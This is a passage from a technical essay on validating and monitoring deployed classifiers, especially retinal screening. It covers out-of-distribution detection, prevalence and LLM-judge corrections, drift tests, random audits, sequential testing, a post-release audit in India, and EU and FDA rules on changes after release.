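so a departure counts for more in a direction where the training pictures hardly vary. The score uses the nearest category.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this approach is misconceived, because developers want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution and these methods measure something else. A distance between features shows whether the input produces unusual features, and a low maximum probability shows that the network is unsure which of its categories to choose. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both.

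The clearest demonstration used a network that classified pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores based on probabilities did badly because the networks were unsure about ordinary pictures that contain several objects, but sure about many strange pictures. A threshold set to keep 95% of familiar pictures also let through more than 60% of strange ones, on average over 14 models.

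Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 uploads, 100 of them out of range, and uses the score to decide which to classify. If 95% of the normal uploads and 60% of the out-of-range ones pass, the clinic rejects 535 uploads, 495 of them normal, and still classifies 60 that are out of range.

The usual remedies didn't help much. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines with a third category, "other", made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in "other", but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Training a network to be unsure about a large set of outside pictures lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than ten points. Larger models did better, but performance improved slowly with size. A separate detector, trained on both familiar and strange pictures using the features of a very large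 model, still made errors that no score based on those features could avoid.

Later work partly supports Li and colleagues. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) built a new test from strange pictures hidden in ImageNet's validation set, and every ordinary classifier it tried accepted most of them at the same 95% threshold. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that which score works depends heavily on how the classifier was trained, so a good result for one network is weak evidence about another. But *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced one poor result, an AUC of 0.326, to a test that had included a category from the training set among its "strange" pictures. Correcting the test raised the AUC to 0.911. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, but it shows that faulty tests cause some of the failures blamed on the scores.

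A further objection applies even to a perfect detector. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that users want to stop wrong verdicts, which are not the same as verdicts on out-of-range inputs. A classifier trained on photographs from one camera may do well on photographs from another and badly on some from the first. In their experiments, very good detection of out-of-range inputs could give a false impression of safety. They would instead judge a monitor by the classifier errors it catches. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies these ideas to landing aircraft by camera, also describes out-of-range detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

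*Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) found that when detectors wrongly flagged familiar pictures, the classifier had misclassified a disproportionate share of them. A mistaken flag can therefore still point to a wrong verdict. Checking the range is also worthwhile apart from catching errors, because a director who accepts only verdicts that her evidence supports has good reason to refuse the second camera's photographs until someone tests them. She hardly needs a score to identify those photographs, because the file records the camera model. Scores are more useful for pictures that nobody thought to exclude, such as the insurance card.

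*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes using two scores with separate thresholds, one for whether the input is in range and one for whether the verdict is correct, and accepting a verdict only if it passes both. It counts every accepted out-of-range input as an error. Adding the range score helped noticeably when the out-of-range inputs were very different from the training pictures, but only marginally when they were similar. A clinic is more likely to receive inputs of the similar kind, such as a slightly unusual retina, so the benefit there may be small.

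### How much change a verdict can survive

The probabilities a classifier has learnt may be wrong. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, suggest measuring how wrong these probabilities could be without changing the predicted category, rather than estimating how wrong they are.

The method needs a generative classifier, one that learns how probable each combination of category and features is. Call this learned distribution *p*. Now replace a share ε of it with any other distribution at all, *p*\*:

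(1 − ε) × *p* + ε × *p*\*

The robustness of a verdict is the smallest ε for which some choice of *p*\* overturns it. The most damaging choice puts all of its probability on the patient's features combined with the rival category, which leads to a simple formula. If *d* is the learned probability of the verdict together with these features, minus that of the runner-up together with the same features, then

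robustness = *d* ÷ (1 + *d*)

Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease from patients' records. Of all patients, 6% have both the disease and the same combination of features as one woman, and 2% have that combination without the disease, so the classifier is 75% confident that she has the disease. Here *d* is 0.04 and the robustness is about 0.038. A man has a much rarer combination, which 0.06% of patients have with the disease and 0.01% have without it. The classifier is 86% confident that he has the disease, but the robustness is only about 0.0005. A tiny error in what the classifier learnt could reverse its judgement of him, and such an error is easy to make because the training set contains so few patients like him.

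Detavernier and De Bock first tested the idea on artificial data, with naive Bayes classifiers trained on 25, 50 or 100 cases. They ranked the classifiers' judgements by robustness or by one of five uncertainty scores, then measured accuracy on the highest-ranked judgements. Robustness did about as well as the uncertainty scores with 100 cases and no distribution shift. It did better when the training sets were smaller or came from a shifted distribution.

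Results on real data were more mixed. In *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025), the same researchers found that no method was best overall. On one set of heart scans, accuracy averaged over all refusal rates was 94.6% with an uncertainty score and 57.4% with the robustness formula above. On a set of school results, a robustness score computed by perturbing each part of the classifier separately reached 92.8%, compared with 89.0% for uncertainty. Averaging the two rankings, with weights chosen on the training set, was usually best or close to it. Their 2026 study again found robustness competitive. Robustness also doesn't require retraining the classifier several times, as the stronger uncertainty scores do.

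The evidence so far comes from small models with a few discrete features. The formula doesn't apply to the retinal network, which estimates the probability of damage given a photograph but not the probability of the photograph itself. Robustness also only ranks judgements and doesn't give the probability that each is right. If every photograph of a certain harmless scar was mislabelled in training, the network's wrong judgement of that scar could be very robust.

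### When only the total is acceptable

The health ministry can correct the biased total it gets from counting "refer" verdicts, even when nobody should believe those verdicts one at a time. Write π for the true share of cases. The share of patients flagged, *q*, consists of correct flags and false alarms:

*q* = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

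π = (*q* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 13.5% of patients, the true share of patients with the condition is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 ÷ 0.85 = 10%. A third of the flags are wrong, and we can't tell which ones from this calculation.

At a true share of 1%, the same classifier flags 5.85% of patients. About 85% of those flags are false alarms, but the corrected total is still 1%. With 10,000 patients, chance would move that total by only about half a percentage point either way. The ministry should therefore accept the total, but nobody should accept the individual judgements as diagnoses.

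The ministry should use this formula only if it has good reason to trust the two error rates for these patients. Suppose the specificity has fallen to 94% and the ministry still uses 95%. If 10% of patients have the disease, the estimate is 11.1%, which is tolerable. If 1% have it, the estimate is about 2.2%, more than double the true figure. The formula can also give a negative estimate, if the classifier flags fewer patients than the assumed false-alarm rate alone would produce. The ministry should then suspect its error rates before concluding that no one has the disease.

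### Totals from language-model judges

Developers of language models face the ministry's problem when they use one model, the "judge", to mark another's answers. The judge labels thousands of answers right or wrong, and the developers report the share marked right as the tested model's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction. People mark a smaller set of answers, the developers use these marks to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the confidence interval has to allow for uncertainty in those estimates.

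That uncertainty can be large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 96.8%). The researchers used these rates to correct its totals over 65,704 pairs. But with three errors in 94, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. If GPT-5.4 had marked 10% of pairs as similar, the corrected share could be anywhere from about 1% to about 10%, and judging more pairs would not narrow that range. The researchers sensibly included this uncertainty in their intervals by repeatedly redrawing the two rates as well as the papers. They acknowledge assuming that both rates stay constant across all the pairs.

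The correction becomes unreliable as the judge gets closer to guessing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the formula cannot be used when sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, because its denominator is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction is unstable when the denominator is small. With both rates at 60%, for example, the denominator is 0.2, so the correction multiplies any error in the share flagged by five.

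An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human marks and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on new answers − judge's average on the human-marked answers)

Suppose people mark 62% of 200 answers as correct, while the judge marks 66% of those answers and 63% of 5,000 others as correct. The judge's rate is 3 points lower on the larger set, so with λ at 0.8, the estimate is 62% − (0.8 × 3) points, or 59.6%. The developers choose λ to reduce the variance, so they give little weight to a judge that tracks the human marks poorly. The human-marked answers have to be a fair sample of the tested model's answers.

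Rogan and Gladen's correction could take less work, because the developers could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model, but only if those rates are the same for each model. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both. Its specificity is 95% for the first model but only 85% for the second, whose wrong answers are more fluent. If the developers use 95% for both, the corrected accuracies are 60% and about 65%, so the second model appears better because the judge misses more of its mistakes.

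## Monitoring the conditions and withdrawing acceptance

A classifier's error rates can change after the test, just as a judge's error rates can differ from one model to the next. This may happen if the clinics replace a broken camera, open a branch near a university or start seeing patients on a new medicine. A locked classifier keeps producing verdicts in the same way, so the staff may not notice that more of them are wrong. The director needs a way to detect this, and she should decide beforehand how she will respond.

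### Three things to watch

Inputs can stop meeting the written conditions, for example when a technician installs a new sensor. This is the easiest change to detect because the specimen specification includes a check for every condition.

The mix of cases can change while every patient still meets the conditions, and predictive values and average accuracy change with it.

The link between a photograph and its correct label can also change, which researchers call concept drift. This change may not be detectable from unlabelled photographs. Suppose 100 of next year's 1,000 photographs show pale spots, about as many as this year, and the classifier marks those 100 "refer" and the rest "do not refer". In one scenario, the spots are deposits from leaking blood vessels, as before, and 90 of the 100 eyes are damaged. In another, better treatment has made such deposits rarer, but a new medicine leaves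 harmless spots that look identical, and only 40 of the 100 eyes are damaged. In both scenarios, 10 of the other 900 eyes are damaged.

The classifier is right about 980 patients in the first world and 930 in the second. But the photographs, verdicts and confidence levels are the same in both, so any calculation that uses only those must give the same answer. An estimate of 98% is five points too high in the second world. The safest compromise, 95.5%, is off by 2.5 points in either. A better algorithm can't remove this error, but a specialist would soon be able to tell which world it was by examining a few dozen of the patients with spots.

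### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The usual automatic check is a two-sample test, which asks whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes one feature, such as age, and finds the largest gap between the share of old cases below some value and the share of new cases below it. Banks often use the population stability index, which sorts a feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

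index = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Many companies raise an alarm when the index passes 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features, when nothing had changed. The index passed the alarm threshold on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Random variation explains much of this. With ten bins and 50 records, it alone gives each feature an index of about 9 ÷ 50 = 0.18, so at least one of 14 features will nearly always pass 0.2.

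The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised a false alarm on less than one day in 30 at every batch size, and it detected the change on up to 90% of days when Singh added 20 years to people's ages. The false-alarm count is surprisingly low, because the test's 5% error allowance permits one or two false alarms in 30 days even for a single feature. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it. The stability index results are easier to believe.

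A detector can also be right that the inputs have changed when the change does no harm. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, compared detectors on 14 real shifts, using classifiers that read a table of labelled examples along with each new case. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which left seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones. They set each detector to raise an alarm on 5% of batches when nothing had changed. Averaging their results over each group of seven gives these rates:

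| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, a two-sample test on many features at once | 94% | 83% |
| H-divergence, another two-sample test | 89% | 91% |
| Maximum probability | 95% | 55% |
| CALD with the TabICL classifier | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with the TabPFN classifier | 77% | 53% |

If harmful and harmless shifts were equally common, harmless ones would trigger nearly half of MMD's alarms and a little under a third of those from CALD with TabICL.

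CALD, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, briefly retrains the last part of the classifier to change its classifications of the new batch while still classifying some old labelled cases correctly. These two goals conflict when the new cases resemble the old ones, so if the classifier can easily achieve both, the new cases are probably different. The researchers chose one of the method's settings separately for each shift, using data they knew had shifted, although they report that a fixed setting did about as well on average.

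"Harmless" is also a generous label here. Two of the seven shifts labelled harmless lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points, which would worry a director who tolerates a drop of only two. Another raised accuracy by 9.4 points, but nearly every detector in the comparison still raised an alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues explain why no monitor of this kind can track harm exactly. As long as the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, accuracy falls only if more cases are of the kinds on which the classifier makes more mistakes, but a detector responds to any shift in the inputs. In the earlier example, the retinal classifier was wrong about 20% of patients under 40 and 4% of the others. If a tenth of the patients are now 70 instead of 50, and the error rate is 4% at both ages, accuracy doesn't change. If they are now 30, the overall error rate rises by 1.6 percentage points. A detector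 could easily measure the two shifts as equally large.

An alarm from a two-sample test is therefore a reason to look for a cause and collect some labels, but it's poor evidence that the classifier's judgements have got worse. If the test raises no alarm, that is no evidence that the meaning of the labels has stayed the same.

### Estimating the mix of cases

If the disease becomes rarer but diseased and healthy eyes each look the same as before, the clinics can estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled photographs. Rogan and Gladen's correction does this from the count of "refer" verdicts. Another method, EM, uses the classifier's probabilities. It averages them to get a first estimate of the prevalence, adjusts each patient's probability to that estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles.

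Suppose a classifier calibrated at 10% prevalence gives only two probabilities, 80% and 2.2%. At a new clinic, 4% of patients get the higher one, so the average probability is 5.3%. Adjusting the probabilities to a prevalence of 5.3% lowers the average to 3.8%. Repeating the adjustment with each new average lowers it to 3.1% and eventually to 2.3%, where it settles. The first average was more than twice as high as it should have been because the probabilities were still based on the old prevalence.

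EM needs probabilities that are already well calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes EM as the best-performing method of its kind in earlier work, and proposes an alternative that relies on a weaker form of calibration. Neither method would help with the medicine that leaves harmless spots, because the medicine changes how healthy eyes look.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

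Some methods estimate accuracy itself. The simplest uses the classifier's average confidence as the estimate, so an average confidence of 93% gives an estimated accuracy of 93%. Most networks are overconfident, so this estimate tends to be too high. A common improvement uses old labelled photographs to find a confidence threshold. If the classifier categorised 95% of them correctly, the developers choose the threshold that its confidence exceeded on 95% of them. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 88% of the new photographs, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

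Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested such methods on 197 shifts. Most were artificial distortions of small everyday pictures, and seven were collections of skin photographs from other institutions. Their best method, which combines several confidence scores and calibrates each category separately, gave accuracy estimates that were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. Its sensitivity estimates were off by 15.8 points on average. The director's limit on missed cases is 5%, so she can't use estimates with errors that large to check whether the classifier still meets it.

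The results also depend on the kind of shift. Li and colleagues mainly studied changes in how pictures are taken, which do not change the correct label. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that, for radar detectors in changing surroundings, most of one method's estimates were within ten percentage points of the true error rate. The method uses the mix of categories in the training data as its reference, so it is risky where that mix changes.

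*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. The paper's classifier predicts which users of a music service will cancel. Recorded listening drops, either because people are listening less or because a database fault has set half the users' activity to zero. People who listen less are more likely to cancel, but the fault doesn't make anyone cancel.

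One way to estimate the classifier's performance is to give more weight to old users with low activity, which assumes that low recorded activity still predicts cancelling as well as it did. Another is to lower the recorded activity of old users and keep their labels, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate of the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations caught with the share of flags that are correct:

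| What really changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting old users | Altering old users' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is true but does worse than assuming no change when it isn't. Both methods also did worse than assuming no change when the two changes happened together.

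Leest and colleagues recommend recording what happens inside the database, such as which users' records failed to match, so that engineers can reproduce each fault on old labelled data. They tested this on real data with simulated faults. Similarly, if photographs become darker, the clinics may be able to tell from the repair log whether a flash is failing or more of the patients have cataracts. This approach helps with observable changes, but it assumes that the link between patients and their correct labels stays the same.

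### Random audits with fresh labels

The most direct check is to have specialists label randomly chosen cases without seeing the classifier's verdicts. Suppose the clinics let the classifier withhold verdicts on the fifth of photographs it is least confident about, which lowered its error rate to 2% in the earlier example, and the director tolerates 2%. Each month, specialists examine 200 randomly chosen patients who received a verdict, and nine or more classifier errors raise an alarm.

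At a true error rate of 2%, the specialists would expect four errors. The binomial formula gives the chance of nine or more:

| True error rate | Expected errors in 200 | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 2% |
| 3% | 6 | 15% |
| 5% | 10 | 67% |
| 7% | 14 | 94% |

False alarms occur in about one month in 50. If the error rate rises to 5%, the chance of an alarm is about two in three each month, and the chance of missing the rise for two months running is about 11%. A rise to 3% could easily last half a year without an alarm, and by then 50% more patients would have received a wrong verdict than without the rise.

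A month without an alarm is weak evidence that the classifier is still reliable. Eight errors don't trigger an alarm, but the true error rate could then be as high as about 7%, using the same kind of upper bound that the developers used in the original test.

The audit is also much better at detecting extra false alarms than extra misses. At 10% prevalence, only about 20 of the 200 sampled patients have the disease. If the classifier began to miss an extra quarter of them, it would make about five more errors a month, and the total would reach nine only about half the time. At 1% prevalence, the sample would contain about two diseased patients, and the classifier could miss both without the total reaching nine. The director should therefore set a separate limit for misses and check extra patients from groups where the disease is common, weighting the results to match the clinics' actual mix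 of patients.

### Checking continually

The monthly rule has a 2% chance of a false alarm each month, or about a 22% chance of at least one over a year. The director also has to wait until the end of the month to apply it. If she checks the count every day and withdraws acceptance as soon as it seems bad, she will get more false alarms, for the same reason that developers can't keep adding patients until a classifier passes.

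With a sequential test, she can check the results after every case. One version keeps a running number that starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 0.05 ÷ 0.02 = 2.5, because an error is 2.5 times as likely at a 5% error rate as at 2%. Each correct verdict multiplies it by 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.97. The test raises an alarm if the number reaches 50.

At a true error rate of 2%, the average multiplier is (0.02 × 2.5) + (0.98 × 0.95 ÷ 0.98) = 1. The running number therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one coin has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever holding 50, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2% over the whole life of the classifier, however often the director checks the number. If the error rate is 5% from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 260 cases on average, or about six weeks of audits.

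After a long good record, this version is slow to detect a rise in errors. After a year at a 2% error rate, the running number will be close to zero, and if the rate then rises to 5%, the number may take about ten months to reach 50. The director can avoid this delay by resetting the number to 1 whenever it falls below 1. She then detects a late rise much sooner, but gives up the lifetime guarantee and has to choose a threshold that makes false alarms acceptably rare.

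Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a different sequential test and try to reduce the number of human labels needed. They track the average error since the start and raise an alarm when a cautiously low estimate of it exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. A second model labels many extra cases, and the few human labels are used to correct its bias, as in PPI++.

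In the image test, each time step brought one case with a true label and 15 without. The true average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and true labels alone at about 800. A method that used no true labels never raised the alarm. In a test that monitored a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and true labels alone at about 530. Using a stronger second model brought the alarm forward to about step 450.

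The extra cases therefore saved only a few labels. In most of the tests, Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A director who wanted 2% would have to wait longer for an alarm. The paper's guarantee holds whatever the quality of the second model, provided the cases with true labels are a fair sample of those arriving.

### When acting on a verdict removes the label

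Because only "refer" patients see a specialist straight away, the clinics can't tell from their ordinary records how many cases the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier flags 1,400 of 10,000 patients and specialists find the disease in 950 of those flagged. The specialists' records would be the same whether the classifier had missed 50 cases, for a sensitivity of 95%, or 550, for a sensitivity of 63%.

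The clinics can remedy this by also having specialists examine a random sample of the "do not refer" patients. A 5% sample of the 8,600 would be 430 patients. If three of them had damage, that would suggest about 60 missed cases in total. The estimate is rough because it is based on only three cases, but it doesn't depend on which patients would otherwise have come to a specialist's attention.

Treatment can also change the outcome used as the label. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 hospital patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody acted. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 20 of the 40 cases. Anyone who checks the alerts against later diagnoses will count 20 correct alerts instead of 40, so successful treatment makes the alert look less accurate. If the developers then retrain the model on these records, it will learn that such patients are at lower risk and may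 stop flagging them.

Automated driving has the same problem, because assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. Salako and Muhammad mention researchers who replay simulated drives with and without the monitor. Others have calculated the path a real car would have taken, including how other drivers might have reacted. Such reconstructions depend on the simulator, so the log should mark any label based on a reconstruction. It should also record the software version, the conditions and the inputs from just before each decision, because nobody can reconstruct an event from an error count alone.

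Some labels arrive late. Leest and colleagues mention loan defaults, which appear months after the decision to lend, and fraud, which may be discovered only when a customer complains. Early labels can mislead, because the cases that resolve quickly may differ from the rest. The director can compare cases of the same age, for example by looking only at what was known 90 days after each verdict.

### An audit of retinal screening in India

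*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few large audits of a medical classifier after release. The classifier, ARDA, came from Google and its sister company Verily, and had screened more than 600,000 patients in the state of Tamil Nadu. The researchers drew a random sample of photographs about once a quarter. The published results cover 4,537 patients at 45 sites from January 2019 to July 2023. Three American eye specialists graded each photograph and tried to reach agreement.

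For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stages, ARDA's sensitivity was 97.0% (95% confidence interval 92.6% to 99.2%) and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four of these patients too low, but as moderate, which also leads to a referral, so all 146 patients with severe or proliferative disease were referred. By the rule of three, the true share left without a referral is probably below about 2%. For a wider category that includes swelling at the centre of the retina, 3.7% of affected patients got no referral.

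ARDA couldn't grade 20.9% of the photographs for retinopathy, while the specialists couldn't grade 13.1%. The problem affected 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of the rest. Since an ungradable photograph also leads to a referral, these patients weren't wrongly cleared, but their referrals added to the specialists' work.

The audit has the right basic design, because a random sample includes patients whom the classifier cleared. Its figures may still slightly overstate the classifier's accuracy. The researchers kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. They judged swelling from flat photographs, although cross-sectional scans show it better. Many of the researchers worked for Google or Verily.

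The evaluation would have been slow to detect a new problem with severe disease if used as a monitor. The 146 severe cases come to about eight a quarter, so a fall in sensitivity from 97% to 80% would have added only one or two missed cases each quarter. The headline figures pool four and a half years of data, so one bad quarter would hardly affect them.

The results do not carry over to other products either. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several retinal classifiers in India before the public health service adopted any. Sensitivities ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14.3% to 96.0%.

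### Suspending, narrowing and accepting again

The director should write down her responses to these findings before the classifier goes into use, since it is tempting to explain away an alarm from a system that everyone has come to rely on. Her rules might look like this:

| Finding | Response | What allows normal use again |
|---|---|---|
| An input fails a written condition | No verdict for that input | Repair, or a test that covers the new condition |
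| The mix of patients has changed | Recalculate error rates and predictive values for the new mix | The recalculated rates are within the limits |
| A two-sample test raises an alarm | Look for a cause and label an extra sample | The extra sample shows no rise in errors |
| An audit reaches nine errors | Specialists check every verdict while a second sample is graded | A new test against the original limit |
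| The errors are concentrated in one group | Stop using the classifier for that group | A new test in that group |

A failed condition, such as an untested camera, is enough reason to stop, even without evidence of errors. An audit alarm is harder to interpret because it might be false. If the director waits for a second sample of 200 to reach nine errors as well, false alarms almost disappear, but she will act on a real rise to 5% only 45% of the time. Having specialists check the verdicts during the delay is safer. This requires enough specialists, so a plan for suspension has to include keeping them on staff. Where there are none to spare, suspending a mediocre classifier may leave patients with no screening at all, and she has to weigh that against the classifier's errors.

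Narrowing a classifier's use is often better than stopping it altogether. If seven of nine errors came from patients with type 1 diabetes, the director might keep using the classifier only for patients with type 2. As with the eyelashes, she would then need new cases to test the narrower claim.

Accepting the classifier again should take more evidence than suspending it did. A month with eight errors doesn't trigger a suspension, but it doesn't justify ending one either. To show that the error rate is at most 2%, the developers need to establish the same sort of bound as in the original test, for example by testing 149 new cases without an error. If they have changed the threshold or the weights, the original test no longer applies.

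*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* describes such a change, in which researchers adjusted retinal classifiers using local data. This raised sensitivity while still reducing the clinics' workload. The paper also reports that one classifier couldn't analyse 5.7% of patients, and another 7.8%, because images were missing. A new test should count these patients too.

### When a retrained model changes its verdicts

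Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a classifier may make it worse. It may also change what the classifier is detecting. Suppose the developers retrain the retinal classifier, and the old and new versions disagree about 300 of 10,000 photographs. The developers say the new version has corrected 300 errors, but a critic says it has learnt a different category. The verdicts can't show who is right, because each version is correct by its own standard.

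Specialists can settle much of it by grading the 300 photographs without knowing which version gave which verdict. They should follow the grading guide that was in force when the director accepted the old version, and then, if the guide has changed, grade them again by the new one. With two categories, exactly one version is right about each photograph:

| Result of grading | New version right, by the old guide | New version right, by the new guide | Interpretation |
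|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 of 300 | The guide hasn't changed | Mostly corrected errors |
| B | 60 of 300 | 250 of 300 | A different category |
| C | 60 of 300 | The guide hasn't changed | Mostly new errors |

In the first case, the new version classifies 120 more photographs correctly than the old one, which raises its accuracy by 1.2 points, but it also makes 90 new errors. In the second, the developers have probably trained it on labels that follow the new guide, perhaps one that counts mild retinopathy as a reason to refer. The change may well help patients, but the ministry can't compare this year's totals with last year's, and the director has to decide whether she wants the new category.

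Graders may start to apply the guide differently even if its wording stays the same. For example, if they gradually come to count milder cases as "widespread bleeding", they will label some photographs differently than they would have three years ago. The clinics can check for this by keeping a few hundred old photographs with their original labels and having them regraded each year, mixed in with new ones. If the labels shift consistently in one direction, the graders' standard has probably changed.

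The record therefore needs to include both versions of the classifier, the photographs and verdicts, each edition of the guide, and the source of the labels used for retraining. Before seeing the new version's results, the developers should also write down what they want it to do differently. Even a full record may leave some photographs undecided, such as those showing bleeding at the far edge of the retina, if neither edition of the guide mentions such bleeding.

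### Legal duties after release

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. Organisations that use such a system must monitor it too. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but logs kept only that long would be gone before a "do not refer" verdict could be checked against the next year's photographs.

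These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. The later date is for AI in products with their own safety laws, which in the original Act included medical devices that need an outside assessment. Makers of medical devices already have to monitor their products after sale under separate EU rules.

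The AI Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

The United States has a similar arrangement for planned changes to medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA with its application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be made and tested, and assess their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally need one. Manufacturers must also report to the FDA, normally within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have contributed to a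 death or serious injury.

A plan of this kind could cover retraining the retinal classifier on photographs from a second camera, with a test and a limit fixed in advance. In its guidance, the FDA expects planned changes to keep the device within its intended use, so a plan would be poorly suited to adding a new category of patients to refer.
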